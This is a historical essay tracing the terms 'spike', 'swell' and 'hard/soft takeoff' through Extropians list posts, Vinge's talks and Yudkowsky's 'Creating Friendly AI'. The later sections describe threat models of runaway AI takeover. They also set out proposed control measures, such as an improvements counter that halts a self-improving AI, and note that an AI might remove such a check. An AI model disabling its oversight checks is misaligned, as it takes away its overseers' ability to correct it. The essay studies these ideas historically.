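Damien Broderick, an Australian writer of science fiction and popular science, told the other list members on 1 December 1996 that he was halfway through a book on the Singularity called *The Spike*. He still used Vinge's word, "Singularity", but he thought "Spike" was shorter and easier for readers without mathematics or physics. "You heard it here first, folks," he wrote. Reed planned to publish the book in August 1997, and Yudkowsky reviewed it on the list that month.

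According to Clemmensen, Broderick turned the list's 1996 discussion into the core of the book and quoted many of its members at length. In *STINE*, a passage posted to the list, Broderick (1997) uses the title word differently from Clemmensen. He makes fun of the writer G. Harry Stine, who in 1961 extended a graph of vehicle speeds and predicted near-infinite speed by 1982. Broderick then asks whether the Spike, the Singularity "curving up there in the mid-twenty-first century", is just as much of a mirage, and answers that perhaps it is not. He uses "Spike" for the shape of a graph, regardless of how many people would start the rise.

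Broderick (1998) objected to Clemmensen's usage the day after the May 1998 summary, explaining in *Spike or Swell* that he had meant "Spike" only as a memorable synonym for Vinge's Singularity. For him, the essential point was that exponential change creates a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He did not think the rupture would happen overnight, or even within a year. From a distance, he wrote, people can't tell whether the wall ahead is "swelling or jutting straight up". A swell can therefore be a Spike in Broderick's sense, whereas Clemmensen had defined the two as alternatives.

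Sandberg thought the word worked well enough in their discussion, where speed and self-reinforcing improvement mattered but the limits of prediction did not. Clemmensen apologised. He remembered using "spike" and "swell" as alternatives earlier, but had forgotten that Broderick had since combined them. He proposed going back to "phase change" for the instantaneous scenario. He did not object to Sandberg's suggestion that their original thread was older than Broderick's book. However, Broderick had announced his title eight months before publication, so the thread could have started after the announcement but before the book came out. It is therefore unclear who first called the fast scenario a "spike".

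In February 2001, More, who called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic", wrote that he expected a powerful swell, not a sudden spike. In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) replied that what people experience as a swell looks like a spike on a graph covering thousands of years. He didn't know whether the change would take days, as in *Marooned in Realtime*, because he couldn't tell how much the physical world would slow down each round of upgrades. He hoped it would feel like a swell that people could surf.

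The writer Richard Eckersley heard Broderick speak at a futures conference in Perth and understood "spike" in the horizon sense. Eckersley (2001), in *The end of the world (as we know it)*, describes the spike as a period of change so fast and so large that the future becomes opaque, arriving by 2050 at the latest. He does not mention the small team or the single superintelligence. People who learned the word from the book and people who learned it on the list could therefore mean different things by it. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, admitted that his word had not caught on much outside Australia, and expected a forthcoming book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil to end its use.

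### What the list archives can and cannot show

A mailing list archive is good evidence of what a word meant because, unlike a novel, it records readers' replies. Broderick challenged Clemmensen's "spike" within a day, and Sandberg confirmed the definition of "swell" point by point. The archive is also large. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable copy with about 130,000 messages by 2,000 people over roughly eight years, which later grew to 256,000 messages. However, it is evidence of how a small circle of enthusiasts used a word, and only weak evidence of how anyone else did.

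Time stamps can put messages in the wrong order, so dates need checking against the conversation. Broderick's objection to "spike" is stamped 5:57 a.m. on 10 May 1998, but Sandberg's reply is stamped 4:23 a.m. the same day, and Clemmensen's the previous evening. The cause was probably a computer with the wrong clock or time zone. *Extropians By Subject*, the index to one folder of 1,633 messages, is an extreme case, with dates running from July 1996 to February 2036.

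Some copies also have missing words. The archived text of Clemmensen's reply to Hanson of 23 September 1996 drops words at the ends of lines, leaving the phrase "are already being to assist" in a sentence about using computers to develop computers. The missing "used" appears in Hanson's answer, which quotes the sentence. A search for a term could therefore miss a message where the term stood at the end of a line.

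*Paths to the Singularity* survives because Broderick had saved it. Clemmensen told another mailing list in January 2002 that the paper was lost, and Broderick posted his copy there the same day. Clemmensen also recalled that he had thought at the time that new peripherals were needed. The saved text, labelled version 1.243 and dated 20 April 1996, says that existing hardware "probably suffices". He may have misremembered or been thinking of an earlier version. In either case, later accounts of what people meant are weaker evidence than texts from the time.

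The largest gap is at the beginning, as More wrote in August 1996 that the list had no archive for its first five years. Harvey Newstrom, quoted by Yudkowsky in June 1999, remembered that members had paid to belong and could not copy messages to anyone else. A few traces survive elsewhere, such as a notice of list statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography and privacy, in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. Clemmensen dated his prediction of a Singularity within a decade to May 1996, two months before the public archive began, so the first messages about a "spike" may also be missing from it. They may still exist, because More told Yudkowsky in 1999 that he had kept practically everything since the list began.

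## Vernor Vinge's hard and soft takeoff, 1998 to 2008

In May 1998, Clemmensen and Sandberg agreed on definitions of "spike" and "swell". By September, Vinge was using "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" on the same mailing list, in a discussion of his ideas that Hanson had organised that summer. Vinge's terms described only the speed of the transition, while Clemmensen's also covered who starts it and how many superhuman minds exist afterwards.

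Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one idea properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the roboticist Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. The 13 who did included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, Hanson himself, and several other members of the Extropians list, such as More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky.

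On 17 August Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that the comments, each up to 1,500 words, were online. On 2 September Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, announced that Vinge's replies were online too, and passed on his warning that university work might make him slow or brief. Two weeks of open debate on the list began on 6 September.

### Objections to a fast transition

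More was sure machines would one day reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted much greater intelligence would quickly follow. People already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and cognitive scientists have not yet made anyone smarter. An AI might think faster than one person, he added, but a research community can divide up a problem, and the AI would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. He thought the next step needed better ideas about intelligence and might take years, decades or even centuries. One objection to his comparison with cognitive scientists is Clemmensen's 1996 point that a mind running partly on a computer could reprogram itself as no human can.

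More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world in hours, days or weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of firms and people, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This objection applies even if the machine's own intelligence rises very fast, because the world could change much more slowly.

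Bostrom mainly wanted a clearer definition of Vinge's "singularity". He found at least three separate claims in it, which he called Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and asked whether it would still count as a singularity if the first two came true and the third failed. On speed he was closer to Vinge than to More. He thought that with powerful enough hardware, researchers might need only a few years to produce a superintelligence, and that important features of the world could then change radically in a very short time, even without nanotechnology.

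Hanson questioned the claim that smarter minds produce still smarter minds ever faster. He thought many people imagined a single engineer who repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter and finishes each round sooner than the last. If the task doesn't get harder as fast as the engineer gets smarter, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's letter.

Hanson expected improving intelligence to get harder, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. He added that making thought cheaper once would raise world output once, without making it grow faster afterwards. That last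 argument works for a single improvement, but if each gain in intelligence makes the next one cheaper, output jumps repeatedly, and its growth rate depends on how quickly the jumps follow one another.

Vinge expected a fast transition by analogy with the arrival of humans, an argument he gave in his reply to Bostrom and referred More to. Before humans, life adapted by natural selection, which tests each change in the real world and so can go no faster than real events. Humans can try things out in their heads, which made adaptation several orders of magnitude faster. People are now building devices that can run such simulations faster than a brain can, so Vinge thought it plausible that the next phase would look vertical from the human one. He set out the analogy in a bulleted list, which is missing from the copy of the replies on Hanson's university website, but Hanson quoted it on the mailing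 list on 7 September.

If the next step were a thousandfold speed-up, for example, a century of change would take about five weeks. But Vinge gave no figure, and the analogy provides no way to calculate one.

Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and he gave two counterexamples. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century computers became vastly faster, but growth did not speed up much. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world within a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few decades. Hanson granted that Vinge reasonably allowed for a slower transition, but said Vinge still needed an analysis to support the fast one.

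Finney defended Vinge the same day, in a post included in Hanson's selection. He suggested that computers have little effect on progress until they pass some threshold. He added that within a few decades their total power could exceed that of all human brains, and could then grow to millions or billions of times as much. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered, at its current growth rate it would double every two years or so. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

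### "Soft" and "hard" in Vinge's replies

Vinge used the new terms four times in his replies and explained one of them, in passing. He told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast". He hoped for a slow one, "(soft takeoff)", which he said would be "ever so much safer".

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who refused to analyse anything beyond the Singularity. Vinge replied that he still suspected superhumans would be unknowable, but that he enjoyed speculating about them. In a soft take-off, he wrote, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He didn't explain why, but a slow transition presumably leaves people time to act on what they have worked out.

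Vinge gave his example of a soft takeoff in a reply to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had argued that superhuman machines might not want to dominate people. The example was a scenario of Moravec's in which "old-style humans get the earth, but hardball competition rules elsewhere". So a soft takeoff could include ruthless competition.

"Hard" appears once, in the reply to Sandberg. Vinge agreed with him that even nuclear war would probably have little effect on technological progress. One of the few really deadly developments, he wrote, would be "a hard take-off during an arms race". He imagined two states with military projects to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race would come down to a few final hours in which both sides took enormous risks. Vinge wrote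 that this "might be a real extinction event". The danger in this scenario comes from the rivalry as much as from the speed.

### Three outcomes and a ranking

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a post from Vinge to the list. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence would plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim mentions speed. He then listed three outcomes to plan for:

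- The Singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- There is a hard takeoff.
- There is a soft takeoff.

He wrote that a large variety of mechanisms could lead to either kind of takeoff. His remarks on the individual mechanisms and his ranking of the likeliest scenarios fit together as follows:

| Mechanism | Speed | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained distributed systems | "Very hard takeoff" | First |
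| Intelligence amplification (IA) | Perhaps slow to develop, then perhaps explosive | Tied for third |
| Metaman | Probably a very "gentle" take off | Tied for third |
| AI | "High possibility of a hard takeoff" | Not listed separately |
| The internet; biology | No remark | Not listed separately |

Vinge's second-ranked scenario was a world in which there is no Singularity because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity. The Metaman version shares its name with Gregory Stock's 1993 book about humanity and its machines merging into a global superorganism. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago. He called any betting on the question "really foolish now" and timestamped his odds to the second.

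The scenario at the top of the ranking, "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", is both hard and distributed. The phrase would have been close to a contradiction if "hard" had meant one machine pulling ahead of the rest. Vinge added the last three words because "hard" alone did not settle whether one machine would pull ahead. Clemmensen had defined a spike as ending with one mind, so he would have had trouble writing "a spike with many independent minds".

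Vinge didn't define "fine-grained distribution" in the post. A 1996 essay he had attached to his replies describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them with superhuman power. The boundaries between its minds keep shifting. A very large mind forms to work on a hard problem and later splits into smaller ones, perhaps of merely human size. He compared this with bacteria, which exchange genes across a huge range of types, and with companies, whose knowledge can outlast them. The essay doesn't discuss how quickly such a system would arise, and it leaves open how many organisations would build the machines. It does at least show the kind of world he had in mind, which doesn't resemble one laboratory racing ahead.

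In his reply to More, Vinge had explained how a Singularity might fail to happen. He made up "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by a fixed amount every two years and never takes off. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He suggested watching how engineers build large systems. If their methods stayed deterministic, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, and if they began to use unpredictable, biological approaches, a Singularity was more likely.

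Hanson replied to the post with "O.K. Uncle". He had organised the discussion believing that Vinge had a specific concept backed by analysis. He now concluded that Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about how fast those changes would happen. The complaint was fair, since Vinge gave no argument for putting the very hard takeoff first. But because Vinge's definition of "Singularity" left out speed, it covered both a change that takes days and one that takes decades, so he needed new terms to tell them apart.

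### Yudkowsky's "takeoff time"

On 12 September, four days before Vinge's post, Yudkowsky had used "takeoff" for the length of the transition, writing that intelligence enhancement has "a relatively long takeoff time". Enhancement is a two-stage cycle in which people use technology to become more intelligent, then use their intelligence to improve the technology. An AI that improves itself needs only one stage. The neurosurgical methods he had in mind would also need years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. He therefore expected the real Singularity to come from AI, and thought the slower route mainly made for better stories.

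Yudkowsky uses the word "long" and says the length of a takeoff depends on what drives it. Vinge agreed that an AI takeoff would probably be fast, but he thought a takeoff through intelligence amplification (IA) could develop slowly and then explode, perhaps after growing, unnoticed by the public, out of research that had seemed irrelevant.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff and thought it would be safer, but Yudkowsky thought a hard one would be. Yudkowsky's comment in Hanson's collection divides the Singularity into a slow stage that could last a generation and a final one that could take a fraction of a second. During the slow stage, wealth and power shift, societies break down and a war fought with nanotechnology becomes a threat. He wrote that an AI that arrived quickly would avoid these dangers. On 18 September he estimated that he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years,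 given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain's. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

### The definitions of 2005

Vinge later estimated that, in the fast case, the next step after a machine reached human level would take "maybe 36 hours." The estimate appears in the New York Times profile *NYTimes on Vinge*, which reached the Extropians list in August 2001.

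Vinge (2005) defined soft and hard takeoff in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference that September. In a soft takeoff, "the complete transition takes years", and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and comes "without obvious precursors".

Vinge's examples of soft takeoffs were two forecasts, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot*, and a novel, Stross's *Accelerando*. His only example of a hard takeoff was Bear's "Blood Music". He called the hard scenario plausible and even likely, but gave no reasons in his slides.

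The definitions leave a wide gap, because a transition lasting three weeks or six months is neither hard nor soft. A hard takeoff must also be both short and without warning, and a transition could meet one condition without the other. For example, it might take 50 hours after a decade in which everyone could see it coming. The condition about warning seems to be new, since in 1998 "soft takeoff" had been another way of saying "slow transition".

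Vinge thought there were many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. A hard takeoff would begin so abruptly that it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change. Any warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake, and the event might be beyond rational planning. He suggested that it might be a side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing success that got out of hand, or the climax of a military arms race, as in his reply to Sandberg.

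Vinge saw no point in banning the research because he thought there were very good arguments that bans would fail. He recommended intelligence amplification (IA) instead, hoping that researchers whose own abilities were growing could keep up with events as the runaway approached. He admitted that IA might not slow the transition, but thought it could allow some thought and control during it. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many without ever thinking about the Singularity, and he thought the internet could let very many people follow what was happening and give advice.

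His friend Mike Gannis objected to this plan because humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from their evolution, whereas designers could build a machine from scratch that was much less inclined to destroy. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He proposed encouraging public IA research, because nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading its benefits to as many people as possible.

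The layout of the talk is further evidence that "hard" did not mean "concentrated". Vinge listed possible paths to the Singularity under one heading, including AI, an internet that comes to life, fine-grained distributed systems and IA. He discussed the length of the transition under another and did not tie either kind of takeoff to a particular path.

Vinge gave nearly the same figure three years later. In an interview of 31 March 2008, presented in David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he put a hard take-off at "about a hundred hours or so". He called it "very scary" but did not find it implausible. He said that if the transition took years, people's actions could significantly affect the outcome, and enhanced humans might be better able to understand it and take part.

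### The earliest uses of the pair

The earliest known text with either term is Hanson's comment, which was online by 17 August 1998. Hanson wrote that Vinge saw rapidly accelerating progress instead of a "soft take-off" taking "about a century." Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks and quoted Vinge throughout the surrounding paragraphs. At least two of those quotations, that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable" and that alien civilisations may be too weird to interact with, come from a 1995 interview in *Wired* magazine, which Kelly (2010) reposted in *Singular Visionary*. Hanson was therefore probably quoting Vinge on "soft take-off" too.

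If so, he took the phrase from somewhere else. In the *Wired* interview, Vinge says that people would make smarter machines "soon thereafter", but he doesn't use the word "takeoff" there or in his 1993 essay. Two interviews from 1997 are better candidates. In his replies, Vinge recalls that Max and Natasha More had interviewed him the year before, and that More's doubts about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence had come up. Mark Dery also interviewed him for an issue of the magazine *21C*, which Edwards (1997) announced to the Extropians that April in *Surviving the Singularity*. Usenet discussion groups may hold other early uses.

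"Hard take-off" first appears in Vinge's replies, which were online by 2 September 1998. The web copy of the replies is undated, but Hanson quoted part of them on 7 September, and Vinge refers in them to Moravec's *Robot* as a book due that autumn. The text as a whole clearly dates from that summer, though someone could have changed a single word later. The earliest dated message to use both terms is the post of 16 September.

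The earliest uses found of both terms therefore date from 1998, though Vinge had probably said "soft take-off" before then. The terms were apparently not yet common on the Extropians list, because Clemmensen and Sandberg had discussed the same contrast that May in their own words. Within a few weeks Vinge wrote "soft take-off", "soft takeoff", "soft-takeoff", "hard take-off", "hard takeoff" and "take off", so a search for earlier examples has to include all of these spellings.

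### Where the metaphor may come from

Vinge doesn't explain in any of these texts why he chose "takeoff", and no source confirms any of the possible origins. He may simply have drawn on the ordinary verb "take off". Two other comments in Hanson's collection use the verb without "hard" or "soft". Benford imagined a small part of humanity that "takes off beyond view", and Yudkowsky described a cycle of self-improvement that takes off in software and doesn't stop. Max More compared the Singularity to a rocket ride and joked about tightening his seatbelt.

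Flight explains the noun "takeoff" better than the adjectives, because people rarely call an aircraft's takeoff hard or soft. Pilots do talk about a "soft-field takeoff", but there "soft" describes the ground. The adjectives are more common for landings. In the 1960s engineers distinguished between hard and soft landings of probes on the Moon, and by the 1990s economists were using "soft landing" for an economy that slows down without a recession. Vinge may have borrowed the adjectives from landings. A hard landing is both abrupt and damaging, which would suit his fears about a hard takeoff.

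The economist W. W. Rostow had used "take-off" in the 1950s for the two or three decades in which a country moves to self-sustaining growth, which is close to the idea of a feedback loop. By Vinge's definition, a take-off of this kind would be soft, and historians disagreed about when particular countries had taken off, much as Vinge expected people to disagree about the dates of a soft takeoff. Hanson is an economist, but he was probably quoting Vinge, and his comment doesn't mention Rostow. The reference list for Vinge's 2005 talk doesn't either.

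## Hard takeoff in the Singularity Institute's early documents

Vinge defined "hard takeoff" in a 2005 talk, but Yudkowsky had already defined it in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence published in June 2001. In an earlier document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had described the Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, as the administrative backbone of a project that included a new programming language and a self-optimising compiler. By 2001 he called that plan obsolete, but the Institute still meant to build an AI and expected him to lead the research.

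Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for people. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on Ray Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net on 3 May and mentioned a book-length explanation on the Institute's site, so a draft of the longer work was probably online before its official launch on 15 June. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that several 0.9 versions had circulated. A companion paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), contained his theory of how an AI would think. The speed of a takeoff mattered to this work because programmers can correct an AI that changes slowly but may not have time to correct one that changes very fast.

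### What the glossary entry covers

Yudkowsky defines a hard takeoff as the Singularity scenario in which a mind goes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence" in "days or hours". In the same glossary, a prehuman AI can be as limited as an infant or a tool, so a hard takeoff can begin well below human level. Strong transhumanity means a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. The gap between Einstein and an average person is only weak transhumanity, so an AI that went from average to Einstein's level in an afternoon would not have completed a hard takeoff.

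The glossary defines the Singularity as the transition marked by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and doesn't mention speed. Yudkowsky writes that the world would still change unpredictably if progress somehow stopped just after that point. A hard takeoff is therefore one way for a Singularity to happen. He doesn't always distinguish the two, though, since he calls an AI "Singularity-safed" if it can cope with a hard takeoff.

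The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", but in a table near the start of the paper Yudkowsky contrasts "Slow takeoff; months or years to transhumanity" with "Hard takeoff; weeks or hours to superintelligence". A hard takeoff can last weeks in the table but only days in the glossary. The table's two takeoffs also have different endpoints, so a mind that passed slightly beyond human level in two weeks and then stayed there for a year would fit neither description.

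Yudkowsky had taken part in the 1998 discussion in which Vinge used "soft takeoff", so he very likely knew the term. He may have preferred "slow" because Vinge associated "soft" with safety, and Yudkowsky had argued that a fast transition would be safer. The glossary omits "soft takeoff", but he may still have defined it, since a note at the top says that missing terms may be in the companion paper.

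The surviving PDF is a reissue, and someone has edited the "hard takeoff" entry. It ends with a web address at intelligence.org, the site the Institute used after it changed its name, whereas the May 2001 article gives singinst.org. The editor probably only replaced an outdated link. The phrase "Singularity scenario" is still there, whereas some uses of "Singularity" are gone from the 2013 ebook of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. Yudkowsky's safety proposals elsewhere in the paper also depend on a takeoff that could progress far within an hour. "Days or hours" is therefore probably the 2001 wording, though a copy saved from the Institute's site that year would be better evidence.

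### Why a seed AI might take off quickly

Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which he defined in 2001 as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A later LessWrong wiki page, *seed ai*, credits him with coining the term, which he was already using on the Extropians list in 1998. According to the page, such an AI rewrites its code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include that condition, and he expected programmers to guide the AI's early growth.

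In a 1998 message about More's doubts, Yudkowsky explained why he expected sudden jumps. He thought analogies were of little use because nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. He argued that each gain in a seed AI's intelligence would either make it efficient enough to keep improving itself or fail to, so its history would be a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power.

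Suppose each unit of improvement lets the AI find *k* further units. One initial unit then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … units in total, which is 2 if *k* is ½, 10 if *k* is 0.9, and unlimited if *k* is 1 or more. For the process to neither stop nor run away, *k* would have to stay very close to 1, which would be a coincidence. In 2001 Yudkowsky compared the threshold intelligence for a seed AI with the critical mass of a fission bomb, which works in the same way.

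The argument's weak point is that *k* may change. If the easiest improvements come first, as Hanson had argued in 1998, a reaction that started with *k* above 1 could fade before the AI got far beyond human level. Yudkowsky wrote that all existing AIs behaved as he described, but they had all stopped improving, so they were evidence only for the bottlenecks.

The sum also doesn't include time. If *k* is 1.1, each round's gain doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about seven months if a round lasts a month, and about seven hours if it lasts an hour. In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky allowed that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the "snap" in slow motion. The threshold argument therefore supports a change that is sudden in the AI's own terms, but the 2001 glossary's "days or hours" also requires short rounds.

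Yudkowsky expected short rounds because computers are fast. He notes that neurons fire about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time could run at 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second. At ten million times the speed, an hour is equivalent to more than a thousand years. He thought a machine that made full use of such transistors could conceivably go "a very, very long way in an hour".

But neurons work in parallel, and the glossary puts the whole brain at around 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Matching that would take about 50 million 2 GHz processors if each did one operation per cycle. The first hours of a hard takeoff would therefore need a very large computer or software far more efficient than the brain.

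Yudkowsky's theory of the takeoff threshold partly deals with this. He argues that the threshold depends only on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own source code. If the first working design is inefficient, researchers will need a great deal of computing power to run it. Once it can redesign itself, the same computing power will support a much more intelligent mind. For example, a program that wasted 99.9 per cent of its computing power could in principle become a thousand times more effective without new hardware.

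On this argument, slower progress in AI research leads to a faster takeoff, because computers will be more powerful by the time researchers succeed. A hard takeoff also becomes possible at a lower level of intelligence. The argument assumes that a better design exists and that the AI can find it. A crude program on a huge computer might have plenty of room for improvement but be unable to make the improvements.

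An AI improving its software would eventually reach the limit of the available hardware, and Yudkowsky expected it to get past this limit with nanotechnology. An AI that worked out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, which would be its first tools for building things at the molecular scale. A one-kilogram mechanical nanocomputer of the kind Drexler had described could perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, ten thousand times Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain. Making the proteins would take at least as long as the laboratories needed to fill an order, so this part of the takeoff would run at a human pace. Yudkowsky thought an AI more intelligent than people would be enormously powerful even without such technology.

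### A forecast and a safety assumption

The design document *Creating Friendly AI* treats the hard takeoff as a prediction as well as a worst case for engineers to plan for. Yudkowsky writes that he imagines a very powerful AI arising from an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because this is the conservative assumption and the stakes are highest, but also because he considers it "the most likely scenario".

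Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) explains the engineering sense of "conservative" with a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of the bridge's income should assume half the expected number of users, but the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, a cautious futurist assumes a slow takeoff, because it departs least from experience, while a cautious designer of a Friendly AI assumes a hard one. A system that stays Friendly through a hard takeoff is likely to be safe in a slower one too, but the reverse may not be true.

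Yudkowsky argues that the stakes can justify such planning even if a hard takeoff is unlikely. He compares a superintelligent AI, which would affect billions of people, with a traffic-control AI responsible for a few million drivers. He says that, strictly by expected lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of the first should weigh as much as certainty of the second. About six billion people were alive in 2001, and 0.1 per cent of that is six million, so the arithmetic is roughly right. He adds that he is not a strict utilitarian but thinks the qualitative point holds.

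The tables of assumptions can't be read as a list of his predictions. One of them lists many diverse AIs, possibly evolving in a society of their own, as the conservative case for Friendliness, but by default he expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent and gain nearly absolute physical power.

The plan and the forecast also depend on different evidence. A small chance of disaster is enough reason to prepare for a hard takeoff, but the forecast that a hard takeoff is the most likely outcome depends on the threshold argument being right and each round of improvement being short. A critic of the forecast could therefore accept nearly all the safety advice.

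Yudkowsky also warned that a designer can make the assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible. He wasn't sure that any programming or training would survive into a system's later form if the system was stupid enough when its takeoff began.

### "Controlled ascent" and "Singularity-safed"

Yudkowsky's example of a careless experiment was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as code, and some of the rules altered others. Many of the resulting rules caused errors, and Eurisko discarded them. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched it on, since nobody had run such a system before and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

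He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although they had allegedly put the probability at three in a million, a 1946 paper still examined the danger and showed that it couldn't happen. As far as he knew, nobody had ever considered Eurisko a risk. The comparison is a good argument for checking, but checking a program is harder. The physicists could calculate from known laws, whereas there was no comparable theory for predicting which programs would take off, and Eurisko's failure to do so showed only that one program on one machine was safe.

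An AI is Singularity-safed, in the glossary's definition, if the immediate start of a hard takeoff doesn't automatically mean catastrophe. Yudkowsky recognised three ways to qualify:

- A mature AI has a complete enough understanding of Friendliness that it will probably be able to finish the work itself.
- A young AI has an instruction to slow down and ask for directions if a hard takeoff begins.
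- A primitive self-improving program has a feature that saves its state and halts it if improvement suddenly accelerates.

He used the term "controlled ascent" for slowing down to let the programmers catch up. For a primitive program he proposed an "improvements counter", which would count events such as creating a new heuristic or successfully adjusting a setting. If an average day brought 1,000 improvements, for example, and 50,000 occurred within 24 hours, the system would alert the programmers and shut down. It would have to check the total after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour.

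In a more general version, the counter includes only improvements the programmers haven't approved. They approve the latest changes at the end of each working day, so the total normally stays near 1,000. Even two weeks off would add only 14,000 at the normal rate. At 50,000 the AI stops trying to improve itself but keeps running, and it shuts down only if the total reaches 51,000.

If the rate suddenly rose to a thousand times normal, the AI would reach 50,000 improvements in about 72 minutes and 51,000 a minute and a half later. The programmers would probably arrive to find it switched off. Yudkowsky accepted that almost every alert would be a false alarm, since a sudden jump might soon peter out. He also admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff in which the improvements became better but not more frequent, or one that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000. He thought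 the counter would still provide 90 per cent of the benefit for 10 per cent of the work.

A more capable AI might notice the counter, mistake it for a bug and remove it, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have its own reason to slow down. The programmers would tell it that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. In his illustration, the desirability of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 once the AI has made too many unapproved changes, and to −10,000 if it continues past the second limit.

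This safeguard works only if the AI already cares about being Friendly and believes its programmers. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty, and thought an AI able to understand fully why it should slow down would usually be good enough to handle any speed. A less developed AI could still accept the request if it treated its goals as uncertain and its programmers' statements as evidence about them. This answers the worry about understanding, but part of the goal system must still work properly before the takeoff starts.

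A controlled ascent can't last forever. Yudkowsky described a "Bayesian Boundary", beyond which the AI can predict everything its programmers might say, so hearing it adds no information. He also thought a Friendly AI could not justify a permanent delay, and wrote that he "would be dreadfully, dreadfully nervous during a controlled ascent".

His position had shifted somewhat since 1998, when he welcomed speed as a way to avoid a war fought with nanotechnology. In 2001 he still called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI and saw no good reason for a successfully Friendly AI not to go on to superintelligence as fast as it could. But he now wanted a way to pause a takeoff that began before the AI was ready.

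### Comparison with Vinge's definition

Vinge's 2005 limit, perhaps less than 100 hours, falls within Yudkowsky's "days or hours", but Vinge was describing a transition that ends the human era, while Yudkowsky's entry describes a change in "a mind". An AI that became superintelligent in a locked basement over a weekend would meet the glossary's definition, even if the rest of the world took years to change. Yudkowsky thought that even an unFriendly AI confined to that basement would probably be a total loss for humanity.

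The glossary's version is also more local because it refers to a single "mind". Vinge's top-ranked 1998 scenario, a very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution, does not fit easily into Yudkowsky's wording. A distributed system could perhaps count as one mind, but Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single AI.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention warning in his definition, whereas Vinge included the lack of obvious precursors in his. According to the glossary entry for "near-human AI", such systems would exist "very briefly, if at all" in a hard takeoff, so people shouldn't expect to live for years with machines about as intelligent as themselves. The improvements counter, however, depends on a takeoff having a measurable beginning, so programmers could have a warning even if nobody outside the laboratory did.

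Yudkowsky thought it might be right to keep a hard takeoff secret from the public, because he feared that the news might start a worldwide panic. He allowed that a society used to the idea of the Singularity might be able to watch it happen. He hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who would advise other AI projects and could sign their confidentiality agreements. He wanted any project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call this person, but he didn't want the Evangelist to tell anyone else, "including me".

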